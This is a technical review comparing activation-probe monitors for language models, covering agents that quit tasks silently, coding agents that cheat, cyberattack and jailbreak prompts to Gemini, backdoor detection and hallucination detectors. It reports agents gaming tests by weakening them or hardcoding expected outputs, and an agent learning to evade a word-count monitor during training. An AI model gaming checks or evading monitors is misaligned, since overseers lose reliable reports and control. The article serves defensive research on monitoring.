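Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents that stop before finishing a task but sign off politely, so nothing looks wrong. An agent running on Llama 3.1 8B handled airline and retail requests from a customer simulated by another language model. Only 64 of 660 runs succeeded.

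Their monitor needs no examples of failure. From successful runs, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number in the activation. It then measures how far each step of a new run lies from normal:

z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d

where d is the length of the activation. A step whose numbers all sit two standard deviations from their means has z = 2. The run's score is the highest z of any step.

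| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance on activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 |
| Prompted language model | 0.433 |

The text-embedding baseline turns the agent's words into a vector and measures its distance from the vectors of successful runs. The prompted model, Mistral Small 24B, called 99% of the runs failures. Its task was hard because success depended on the final state of a database that it had no access to.

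The activations clearly beat transcript length and the text embedding, but their advantage over step count is less certain. The planned significance tests didn't include step count, and the 95% intervals overlap (0.708 to 0.857 for the activations, 0.652 to 0.777 for step count). When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the activation score that transcript length could predict, its AUROC fell to 0.679.

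The result for text depended heavily on which model played the customer. With GPT-4o, the text embedding scored 0.805, slightly ahead of the activations at 0.781. With a smaller open model, the text embedding fell to 0.547 and the activations rose to 0.810. These numbers are rough because the two sets of runs had only 21 and 13 successes. But a paper that used only one simulated customer could have concluded either that text did slightly better than activations or that it did much worse.

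On the GPT-4o runs, the distance scored 0.781 when each successful run was left out of the reference used to score it, slightly below a supervised linear probe's 0.793. Including those runs raised the distance's score to 0.842 but made the comparison unfair, because the probe was scored only on runs it had not trained on. The probe also had only 21 successes from which to learn 4,096 weights, so it would probably improve with more data.

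Structure matters even more when the task is to name the step where a run went wrong. On the sets of runs where most agents failed by giving up, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, and no method that Naagarajan and Streif tested on those sets beat it. The rule does well because, when no single action made the task impossible, the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. Only 66 of 596 failures had a decisive step that the researchers could confirm by replaying the run.

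### Coding agents that cheat

Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve a programming problem after being told to pass the tests "by any means necessary". In some runs it could edit the tests, and in others only its own solution. It cheated by weakening tests or by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. Their main score is an AUROC that compares cheating and honest runs on the same problem, averaged over problems, so a detector can't do well just by learning which problems the model tends to cheat on.

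| Detector | All problems | Tests editable | Tests read-only | Added time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 code features | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 1.2 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 | 0.8 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned on the code | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.945 | 11.3 |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 35.7 |
| 88 linear probes combined | 0.974 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 3.2 |
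| Probes with an appended question | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 30.8 |
| MultiMax, other probes and code features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 8.4 |

The code features include how the tests changed and how many expected outputs appear word for word in the solution. The MultiMax probe scores every token and averages the eight highest scores.

The MultiMax probe and the code features are tied on ranking, with a difference of 0.002 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.009). When the agent could edit the tests, the code features were slightly better, and even a single yes-or-no check for whether the tests had changed scored 0.920. The labelling somewhat favors the code features, though, because the model that labelled most of the runs was given the same comparison of old and new tests that the features use.

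MultiMax's lead over the linear probes is also doubtful. It scored 0.987 against their 0.974, but the 0.974 came from an unlucky choice to combine all 88 probes. Smaller combinations scored 0.985 to 0.989, about the same as MultiMax.

The activations are more useful than these rankings suggest. With a threshold that flags 1% of honest runs, the code features caught 75% of the cheating, MultiMax caught 92%, and the combination in the last row caught 99%. MultiMax can also work before the agent has finished, while the code features need the finished files. It scored 0.949 three quarters of the way through the agent's final turn.

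When Jiang and colleagues used word counts to penalize cheating during training, the agent learned to cheat in code with hardly any comments, and the word counts' AUROC on its passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The 22 code features held up for the 240 training steps of the test.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Every method should get the same labelled examples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier using word counts detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.836 when trained on 500 labels and 0.904 when trained on about 5,000. A monitor scoring 0.88 would therefore beat the classifier trained on 500 labels but not the one trained on about 5,000.

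Tuning effort should be equal too. If developers try 50 settings for an elaborate monitor, they should also try about 50 for the linear probe, varying the layer, penalty and pooling rule. For a prompted language model, they should try several prompts and choose among them using the same validation data. Developers tend to spend more time on the method they invented, and they rarely report how much.

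Methods should also use the same layers and tokens, unless the experiment tests whether using more helps. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave all four of their probe types the same six layers, but their linear and MLP probes used only one token, while the axial and covariance probes used the final user and assistant turns. Some of the two larger probes' advantage on Kimi K3 may therefore come from using more text. A linear probe averaged over the same tokens as the larger probes would help test this.

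Text baselines have the same problem. *Why2Speak* found that activations recorded after a model had reasoned predicted its decision much better than word counts from the prompt did. But those word counts left out the model's written reasoning, which may have revealed the decision.

Compute is the hardest to equalize, because the methods use it at different times. A sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train, whereas an appended question adds a little to every request. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probes for developers who can spare the extra compute on each request, and ordinary linear probes for those who can spare neither that nor the compute for a sparse autoencoder. They didn't test fine-tuning a separate model for each task, but they mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods at detecting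 harassment and violence.

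## Decide whether the monitor should read the whole input

A linear probe can read one token, such as the last, or average over all of them. Papers that propose more elaborate probes often add both a curved decision boundary and learned pooling, in which the probe learns which tokens to emphasize. A developer can add either one alone. Curved boundaries usually bring small gains, while learned pooling brings large gains on some inputs and none on others.

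### Curved boundaries

An MLP probe takes the pooled activation z and computes

s = v · ReLU(Wz)

Each row of the matrix W acts as a small linear probe. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and v holds the weights for adding up the rest. Because each small probe contributes only in part of the activation space, the overall boundary can bend.

Oldfield and colleagues bend the boundary by multiplying numbers in the activation together. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts with

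s = b + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

The single sum is an ordinary linear probe, and the double sum is the second-order term, with a weight for every pair of numbers. Activations in Gemma 3 27B contain 5,376 numbers, so the double sum would need about 29 million weights. Oldfield and colleagues replace it with

Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣ · z)²

using 64 learned directions uᵣ, which needs only about 344,000 weights. They train one term at a time, starting with the linear probe, freezing it, and fitting the second-order weights on top. They continue to the fifth order. A developer can stop after any term and still have a working monitor.

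The test used WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, with about 87,000 for training and 1,700 for testing. Every probe took the mean activation as input, so the probes differed only in the shape of their decision boundaries. The MLP had about as many weights as the polynomial. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

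| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 | 85.88 |
| Bilinear (pairs only) | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 | 86.39 |
| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 | 86.40 |
| Fifth-order polynomial | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 | 86.74 |

The polynomial beats the linear probe by about 0.9 points on average, and by 0.04 on Qwen3. The paper's headline gain of up to 10% comes from splitting the test prompts by type of harm. On Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate on prompts about private information and on prompts about stereotypes and discrimination. These were the largest gaps among many categories, each with only a fraction of the 1,700 prompts, so they are probably partly luck.

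Even the average gain is no bigger than the effect of changing the layer. Gemma's linear probe scored 88.03 at layer 32 and 86.86 at layer 40. Oldfield and colleagues also tried 27 combinations of settings for the polynomial and the MLP, and six for the linear probe.

The best evidence for the polynomial comes from data it was not trained on. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, it caught 82.2% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the others, while the linear probe caught 78.7% and wrongly flagged 12.5%. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the polynomial caught 90.0% and the linear probe 85.4%, and the polynomial raised slightly fewer false alarms. These tests used a single layer of one model, but they suggest that a curved boundary may help more on unfamiliar data than the WildGuardMix scores imply.

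Oldfield and colleagues also argue that a polynomial is easier to explain than an MLP, because a developer can calculate how much each pair of numbers added to the score. This may not be much use in practice, because each pair can add very little. For a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb, the total score was 18.11, and the most influential pairs added about 0.005 each.

### Ways to pool tokens

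For an input of n tokens, let sₜ be the probe's score for token t, and hₜ that token's activation. These are the main pooling rules:

| Rule | Score for the whole input |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Moving average | the highest mₜ, where mₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁ |
| Attention | Σₜ aₜsₜ, where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ) |
| MultiMax | the highest sₜ for each head, added up |
| Rolling window | the highest mean of any T tokens in a row |

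In the attention rule, q is a learned vector and aₜ is the weight of token t. Many attention probes have several heads, each with its own q and its own scoring weights, and add up their outputs. MultiMax also has several heads, but each one uses only its highest-scoring token. (Jiang and colleagues' version for coding agents averages the eight highest scores instead.)

Suppose three harmful tokens in a row score 8 each, every other token scores −2, and the monitor flags anything above 0. In a 10,000-token input, the mean is

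(3 × 8 + 9,997 × (−2)) / 10,000 = −1.997

A completely harmless input scores −2, and the difference of 0.003 is far too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The maximum is 8 regardless of the input's length.

Attention is in between. Suppose q · h is 6 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest. Each harmful token then gets e⁶, or about 403, times as much weight as a harmless one. In a 100-token input, the harmful tokens have 93% of the total weight. In a 10,000-token input, they have only 11%, because the small weights of thousands of harmless tokens add up.

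| Rule | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.70 | −1.997 |
| Attention | 7.26 | −0.92 |
| Rolling window of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rolling window of 10, with attention | 7.94 | 7.94 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Maximum | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The fourth row uses an attention-weighted average inside each window. The weighting matters more if the three harmful tokens are far apart, because the plain rolling window's score then drops to −1 and it misses them, while the attention-weighted version still scores 7.78.

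The maximum has the opposite problem. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by chance. If tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless input of n tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

If a monitor flags an input whenever any token's score crosses a threshold, and each token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing it by mistake, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for 100 tokens, 9.5% for 10,000 and more than 99.9% for a million. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so false alarms rise more slowly in practice, but a threshold that works on short inputs can still be far too low for long ones.

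Attention adds very little computation to a running model. The monitor doesn't have to go back over earlier tokens each time a new one arrives. For each head, it keeps the current average A and the total weight so far, and updates the average with

new A = A + β × (new token's score − A)

where β is the new token's share of the total weight, including its own.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks that unfold over several turns. They set the probes' thresholds using other short prompts. For testing, they added long prompts, new multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks, which are attack prompts altered to get past safeguards.

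The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. The long attacks placed a harmful request before, after or in the middle of similar code. Kramár and colleagues started with 2,147 of these attacks but removed 1,711 because their harmful requests also appeared in the short training data.

They combined the results into one weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate cybersecurity question, because nearly all real requests are harmless. Here are the main results, all in percent:

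| Monitor | Short harmless flagged | Long harmless flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.35 |
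| Rolling window with attention | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
| Design found by automated search | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 2.53 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 2.38 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.04 |

The mean-pooled linear probe missed almost every long attack and the attention probe missed 88%, though both caught at least 86% of the short attacks. The moving average and MultiMax caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged many long harmless prompts. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 1.1% of the short ones. The rolling window with attention was a good compromise. It uses windows of ten tokens, so a short request can still stand out, but one stray token has less influence than when the probe takes the maximum.

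Adding long prompts to the training data worked at least as well as using a better pooling rule. When Kramár and colleagues did this for the attention probe, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 88% to 1.3%, and its weighted error was the lowest of any probe. However, training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for million-token prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The rolling window performed almost as well without any long training prompts.

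No pooling rule handled multi-turn attacks well. The moving average caught 95% of them, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The other probes in the table missed at least a quarter of the attacks. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so adding more seems the obvious thing to try next.

### How much of the gain is real

The linear baseline was probably too weak. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on 12 public datasets, on topics such as ethics and news, using Gemma 2 9B. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while a logistic regression from earlier work, which is also linear, had 0.944. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes. The attention probe scored 0.975, which is 0.16 above their linear probe but only 0.03 above the logistic regression.

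The paper doesn't report results for a well-trained logistic regression on Gemini, so poor training may explain some of the linear probe's 6.18% error. Poor training is unlikely to explain the probe's errors on long attacks, because a short request barely changes a mean over hundreds of thousands of tokens, however well the probe is trained.

The attention, MultiMax and rolling-window probes also pass each token through a small MLP before pooling, so they have a curved boundary as well as learned pooling. The main Gemini results don't include an MLP with plain mean pooling, which would help separate the two effects. On a public dataset of commonsense morality questions, logistic regression scored 0.83, an earlier attention probe without an MLP scored 0.86, and the new attention probe with an MLP scored 0.94. The training setups differed, but the curved boundary seems to have contributed more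 than attention did on that dataset.

Probes start from random weights, so training the same design again gives a different probe. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the run with the lowest validation error. Compared with the median run, this cut the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average. The choice of design mattered more, since the median run's error was 6.4% for the mean-pooled linear probe and 2.5% for the best design. But some designs that use the maximum varied so much between runs that someone who trained one only once could easily overrate or underrate it. For one of them, the error was 7.6% for the median run, 4.5% for the selected run, and 2.2% for the run that did best on the test data.

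Resampling the runs many times tested whether the gains would hold up in another 100 runs. The rolling window with attention beat both linear probes in every resample, and beat plain attention in more than 99%. It beat the design from the automated search in only 51%, so those two are tied.

The search used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs. Kramár and colleagues picked out two, both similar to MultiMax. The later one uses each head's lowest score as well as its highest. The error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, a smaller drop than expected from the search's own scores, partly because the search favored runs that scored well by chance. The search also had an advantage over the hand-built designs because its validation data included some long prompts.

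The ranking also depends on the weight given to missed attacks. When Kramár and colleagues cut that weight to a fifth of its original value, plain attention rose from ninth place to joint third, even though it now missed 92% of the long attacks. The weighted error is useful for choosing a monitor for Gemini, but a company with different priorities would need to look at the separate error rates.

### Tests on shorter inputs

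Learned pooling has a much smaller advantage on ordinary conversations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of probe on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which an AI's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on prompts written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets.

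Attention did best on the development data, but its lead over the mean was small. A simpler rule, which weights each token by its own score, did slightly better than attention on the test data. Using only the last token consistently worked badly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, which would favour rules that use every token. The maximum did nearly as well on one set of medical texts, perhaps because a few specific words were enough to identify the answer.

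The mean also did best with small training sets. This makes sense because an attention probe has to learn which tokens to attend to as well as how to score them. It can also attend to the wrong tokens. For one request about a signal jammer, the probe's scoring weights correctly treated "jammer" as high-stakes, but its attention went mostly to "research" and "purposes", and it classified the request as low-stakes.

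The best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, so better pooling left plenty of room for improvement. Training on examples from the target dataset helped more clearly, with a significant improvement from as few as 32 labelled examples, half of them high-stakes.

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, compared pooling rules on two small Gemma models and a wide range of classification tasks, most unrelated to safety. On its main collection of datasets, attention probes with eight heads mostly beat the mean, but results for a single head were mixed. On a second collection, where the last token already worked better than the mean, eight heads had no clear advantage over the last token. This is surprising because these attention probes can learn to put all their weight on the last token, but evidently they don't always do so.

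EleutherAI also found that the mean probe did better when trained with L-BFGS, a standard method for fitting logistic regressions, than with AdamW, which EleutherAI used for the attention probes. Kramár and colleagues trained their linear probe with AdamW too, which may be one reason it did poorly. A fair comparison can therefore use different optimizers for different probes.

### Covariance pooling

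Covariance pooling preserves information about which features are active on the same token, which mean pooling loses. Suppose one feature responds to explosives and another to instructions. A request for bomb-making instructions might activate both on the same tokens, while a news report about a bombing followed by a recipe activates them on different tokens. If each feature's average activation is the same in both texts, mean pooling gives them identical values for these features.

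If X is a table with one row per token and one column per number in the activation, covariance pooling computes

M = (XL)ᵀ(XR) / n

The learned matrices L and R reduce each activation to a short list of features. Each entry in M is the product of two features, averaged over all tokens, so it is large if the two tend to be active together. The probe computes a weighted sum of these entries. Because each entry is an average over tokens, a short harmful passage in a very long input can have almost no effect on M, just as it can have almost no effect on the mean.

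Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (2026) tested the method on a model that reads DNA. Compared with the mean, the method improved R², the share of variation that a prediction explains, by 52.9% for biological measurements along the genome. It improved AUC by 8.4% for predictions of what genes do. Goodfire describes these experiments as small-scale, and they provide little evidence about detecting lies or misuse. The evidence on language models is mixed. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage tests, the covariance probe clearly led on Kimi K3 but not on most of the other large models.

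### When learned pooling paid off

A short piece of evidence is easier to miss in a long input. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) shows this for hallucinations in long factual answers. On Mistral-Nemo, the maximum beat the mean by 8.1 AUC points when answers were capped at 256 tokens and by 12.1 points when the cap was 1,024. On another model, the gap was only about one point at both lengths. The maximum is a fixed rule, so these gains did not require training a probe to find the relevant parts of the input.

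An attention probe can do worse than a mean-pooled linear probe on longer texts if it doesn't get enough useful training examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared matched probes of each type at detecting harmful answers. Even with balanced training data, the attention probe was substantially worse on longer answers, though close on short ones. The paper suggests that when unsafe examples are rare, training provides little signal about which tokens reveal them. In a more standard training setup, the two probes did about equally well.

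When the monitor runs also makes a difference. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested four pooling rules on answers from Qwen2.5-32B. For complete answers, the mean had the highest AUROC, at 0.982, followed by the last token at 0.972, a rolling window at 0.971 and attention at 0.965. The order changed when the probes scored each answer as the model wrote it and could raise an alarm at any point:

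| Pooling | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers flagged | Median point of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% of the way through |
| Last token | 61.8% | 14.5% | 26% |
| Rolling window | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Attention | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15% |

A developer who wants to stop harmful answers partway through should therefore prefer the rolling window, even though it looks slightly worse on complete answers.

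Attention probes sometimes win direct comparisons. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) compared four kinds of probe on the same layer of Llama 3.2 1B, using the same data. The attention probe was the strongest safety monitor, ahead of probes that used the mean, a score-weighted average, or an MLP on the mean. The MLP had a curved boundary but no learned pooling, so its weaker result suggests that attention itself helped.

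Before replacing the mean, it also helps to check which tokens it includes. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), which used texts of at most 512 tokens, a probe reading the last token had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over every token. Averaging only the response tokens raised the mean's AUROC to 0.932, closing most of the gap to the last-token probe without learned token weights.

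For short inputs that resemble the training data, a developer should start with the mean or the last token, whichever does better on validation data. Attention is worth trying when there are many labelled examples and only some of the tokens matter. If real inputs can be much longer than the training examples, a rolling window with attention is the better choice, and its threshold should be checked on long harmless inputs. If the budget allows, training on long examples may make this special pooling rule unnecessary.

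## Decide whether to track how activations change

The mean, the maximum and attention don't use the order of the tokens, and a probe on one layer doesn't use the other layers. Several research groups think this discards useful evidence. In their view, the way activations change across tokens or layers can reveal misbehavior even when each activation looks ordinary by itself. Measurements of these changes are the dynamical features mentioned in earlier sections.

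A monitor can track how activations change across layers or across tokens. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) favor layers. They argue that on a normal prompt, activations change in small, coherent steps from one layer to the next, but that a jailbreak diverts the model's computation and causes abrupt jumps. In their account, the jumps also occur when a prompt contains the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker has trained into the model.

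*HD-NDEs* (2025) argues for tracking activations from token to token. It compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question that end in the same few words. The activations at those last words look nearly identical, so a probe that reads only the last token would struggle to tell the answers apart. However, the evidence is a plot that reduces thousands of numbers to one, which may hide a difference that a probe could use. In *EigenTrack*, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) expect uncertainty to build up as a model writes, so a series of snapshots should reveal more than any single one.

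### The main designs and what they beat

Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints needs no examples of misbehavior. At the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, it subtracts each layer's activation from the next layer's:

δ = h(next layer) − h(this layer)

Min and colleagues call δ the velocity. They measure how far each layer's velocity is from its normal values on 200 clean prompts, using essentially the same distance that Naagarajan and Streif applied to activations to detect agents that give up. They then combine the layers' scores into one, accounting for layers whose scores usually rise and fall together, and set a threshold intended to flag 10% of clean prompts.

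Min and colleagues tested the monitor on 56 combinations of model, task and backdoor attack. The average share of attacks that got through was 0.7% on Gemma 2 9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B and 9.4% on Llama 3 8B. Leaving out one faulty backdoored model each for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3 8B lowers their averages to 1.3% and 4.2%. The monitor also flagged 12.5% to 15.7% of clean prompts, which is far too many for most products.

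The main comparison was with five other defenses, such as fine-tuning the backdoor away or deleting small weights. None of them is a probe. The strongest, CleanGen, checks each token against a clean copy of the model. It let through 1.3% of attacks on Llama, 3.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% on Gemma, so the velocity monitor did better on two of the three models. On jailbreaks, a neural network trained on labelled attacks had a higher AUROC than the velocity monitor, by an average of 0.16 on Llama and 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B, but it needed at least 65 runs of the model per prompt.

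It is unclear how much the subtraction contributes. Velocity was the best of 16 signals that Min and colleagues tried on Llama, but the signals they name don't include the same distance computed on the activations themselves. Reading every layer helped mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, where a version that read only one late layer missed 14.2% of attacks. On the other three models, the two versions differed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

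The monitor may also react to text that is merely out of place. On Llama, it caught all the malicious code hidden in emails but only 43% of the malicious code hidden in programming questions, where code is normal. It performed close to chance at predicting wrong answers to factual questions, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.58. Min and colleagues expected this, because the monitor reads only the prompt and a hallucination develops as the model answers.

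EigenTrack follows the answer as the model writes it. At each step, it gathers the activations of recent tokens from several layers and finds the main directions in which they vary. It then summarizes the result in 22 numbers. One of them is the spectral entropy

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i. With two directions that account for half the variation each, S is 0.69. If one of them accounts for 99%, S is 0.06. Other numbers measure how closely the pattern resembles pure noise. A recurrent network, which reads the numbers one step at a time and carries a memory forward, turns the sequence into a score.

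On three Llama models, EigenTrack's AUROC for hallucinations was 0.842, 0.861 and 0.894. It beat the best of four earlier detectors by 0.02 to 0.03 on each model, but none of the four was a linear probe on the activations. Ettori and colleagues found that the choice among three kinds of recurrent network mattered, but they did not try a classifier without memory on the same 22 numbers. The answers they labeled "hallucinated" are replies to questions unrelated to the passage in the prompt, so a detector could do well just by picking up that mismatch.

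HD-NDEs uses neural differential equations. It treats the tokens' activations as points on a path and trains a neural network f to describe how a hidden state z moves as the path unfolds. In one version, each new token changes z by roughly

change in z = f(z) × (change in activation since the last token)

Another version adds random noise, and a third sets z's starting point and lets z run without further input. A simple classifier is applied to the resulting states.

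On short true and false statements, HD-NDEs beat three earlier probes by an average of more than 14% in AUROC across six models. On Vicuna-13B, for example, the version above scored 0.798 on statements about companies, while the best earlier probe scored 0.698. On four question-answering datasets, the differences were under 6%, and an earlier probe sometimes beat one or two of the HD-NDE versions.

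The choice of statements probably explains much of this pattern. GPT-4o rewrote them so that the true and false versions differed by only a word or two, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". One of the three earlier probes reads only the last token, and another reads only the tokens likely to contain the answer. The main comparisons don't include an attention probe or an ordinary recurrent network, which would also have read the word "doesn't". So the gain may come from reading the whole statement rather than from tracking how the activations change.

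### Twenty-two detectors compared

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) provides the kind of comparison these papers lack. It tests 22 hallucination detectors on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, then tests the most important ones on 11 more models, using two of the datasets.

They first checked the datasets and found that in four of the six, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. Their text control uses TF-IDF word weights, as in the word-counting baseline, to measure how similar an answer is to the reference answer. Without using activations, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular hallucination dataset. It scored 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

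The control needs the reference answer, so nobody could deploy it, and its high score doesn't prove that a probe used the same shortcut. A second test is more convincing. DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's dynamical detector, scored 0.96 on the usual form of HaluEval but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

DRIFT uses four layers between 60% and 85% of the way through the model. It averages each layer's activations over the response tokens, then subtracts one average from the other for each pair of layers, which gives six differences. For each pair, it also computes the length of the difference and the cosine of the angle between the two averages. On Llama 3.3 70B, this gives a logistic regression 6 × (8,192 + 2) = 49,164 inputs.

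Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared DRIFT with two simpler probes. One places the same layers' activations side by side, without subtracting anything. The other is SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023. The version in this test is a linear probe on the last token at one layer. These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B, with some of the other detectors:

| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
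|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT (layer differences) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Same layers, concatenated | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA (one layer) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HalluShift (angle between two layers) | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| SelfCheckGPT (ten extra answers) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Activation variance (ten extra answers) | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Text control | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

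The results across all 12 models are even less favorable to layer differences. On HaluBench, DRIFT averaged 0.879, the concatenated layers 0.883 and SAPLMA 0.879. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT averaged 0.669, the concatenated layers 0.718 and SAPLMA 0.706, and the concatenated layers beat DRIFT on every model. DRIFT was also the slowest, taking about 1.2 seconds per prompt once the activations were available, compared with 0.5 for concatenation and 0.1 for SAPLMA.

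### Why the ablation is decisive

DRIFT beats HalluShift by 0.30 on TruthfulQA, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu take this as evidence that the direction of an activation's change matters as well as its size. But HalluShift reduces the change to a single number and isn't trained on labels, so almost any trained probe might beat it. The concatenation test is much fairer because it removes only the measurements of change and keeps the classifier, pooling and training examples the same.

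A little algebra shows why the result should not be surprising. For any weights w,

w · (h₂ − h₁) = w · h₂ − w · h₁

A linear probe on the concatenated activations from two layers can learn to subtract one layer from the other if that helps, and it can also use information that subtraction discards. Suppose an activation moves from (2, 1) at one layer to (5, 1) at a later one. The difference is (3, 0), and a probe with weights (1, 0) gives it a score of 3. A probe on the concatenated activations (2, 1, 5, 1) gives the same score with weights (−1, 0, 1, 0). An activation that moves from (12, 1) to (15, 1) has the same difference, so a probe on the difference can't distinguish the two cases, but a probe on the concatenated activations can with other weights.

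So with the same four layers, DRIFT's only new information is the 12 lengths and cosines. Its six differences are also redundant, because any three that link all four layers determine the other three. Any paper that feeds layer differences to a probe should report this ablation, since it takes very little work.

Subtraction makes more sense when there are no labelled examples of misbehavior, as with Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints. Neighboring layers have very similar activations, so their difference varies much less than either one does. Suppose a number has a standard deviation of 10 at both layers, with a correlation of 0.99. The variance of the difference is

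100 + 100 − 2 × 0.99 × 10 × 10 = 2

which is a standard deviation of about 1.4. An unexpected jump of 5 is half a standard deviation at either layer, where it would go unnoticed, but 3.5 standard deviations in the difference. A labelled probe could learn to do this subtraction, whereas a distance that treats each number separately can't. This is a good reason to try velocity in an anomaly detector, but it still needs a test against the same distance on raw activations.

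### Conflicting numbers in PARALLAX

PARALLAX reports contradictory results for RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer from supplied documents. In the text, it gives 0.57 as the highest score and calls the dataset unsolved, but in its results table, activation variance scores 0.78. This probe measures how much activations differ across ten sampled answers to the same prompt. If 0.78 is correct, detection on RAGTruth works much better than the text claims, and the best detector does measure how activations vary, though across answers rather than layers.

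The paper also describes the text control as performing at chance on HaluBench, but the table lists its score as 0.77, which would reduce DRIFT's lead over the control from 0.41 to about 0.14. DRIFT's score on the medical dataset is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

Another probe that measures change got the highest score on HaluBench, 0.97. It subtracts the activation just before the answer token from the one just after. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that this probe only works when the prompt contains the answers. HaluBench's prompts don't, so the 0.97 is hard to interpret. They don't report a version that concatenates the two activations.

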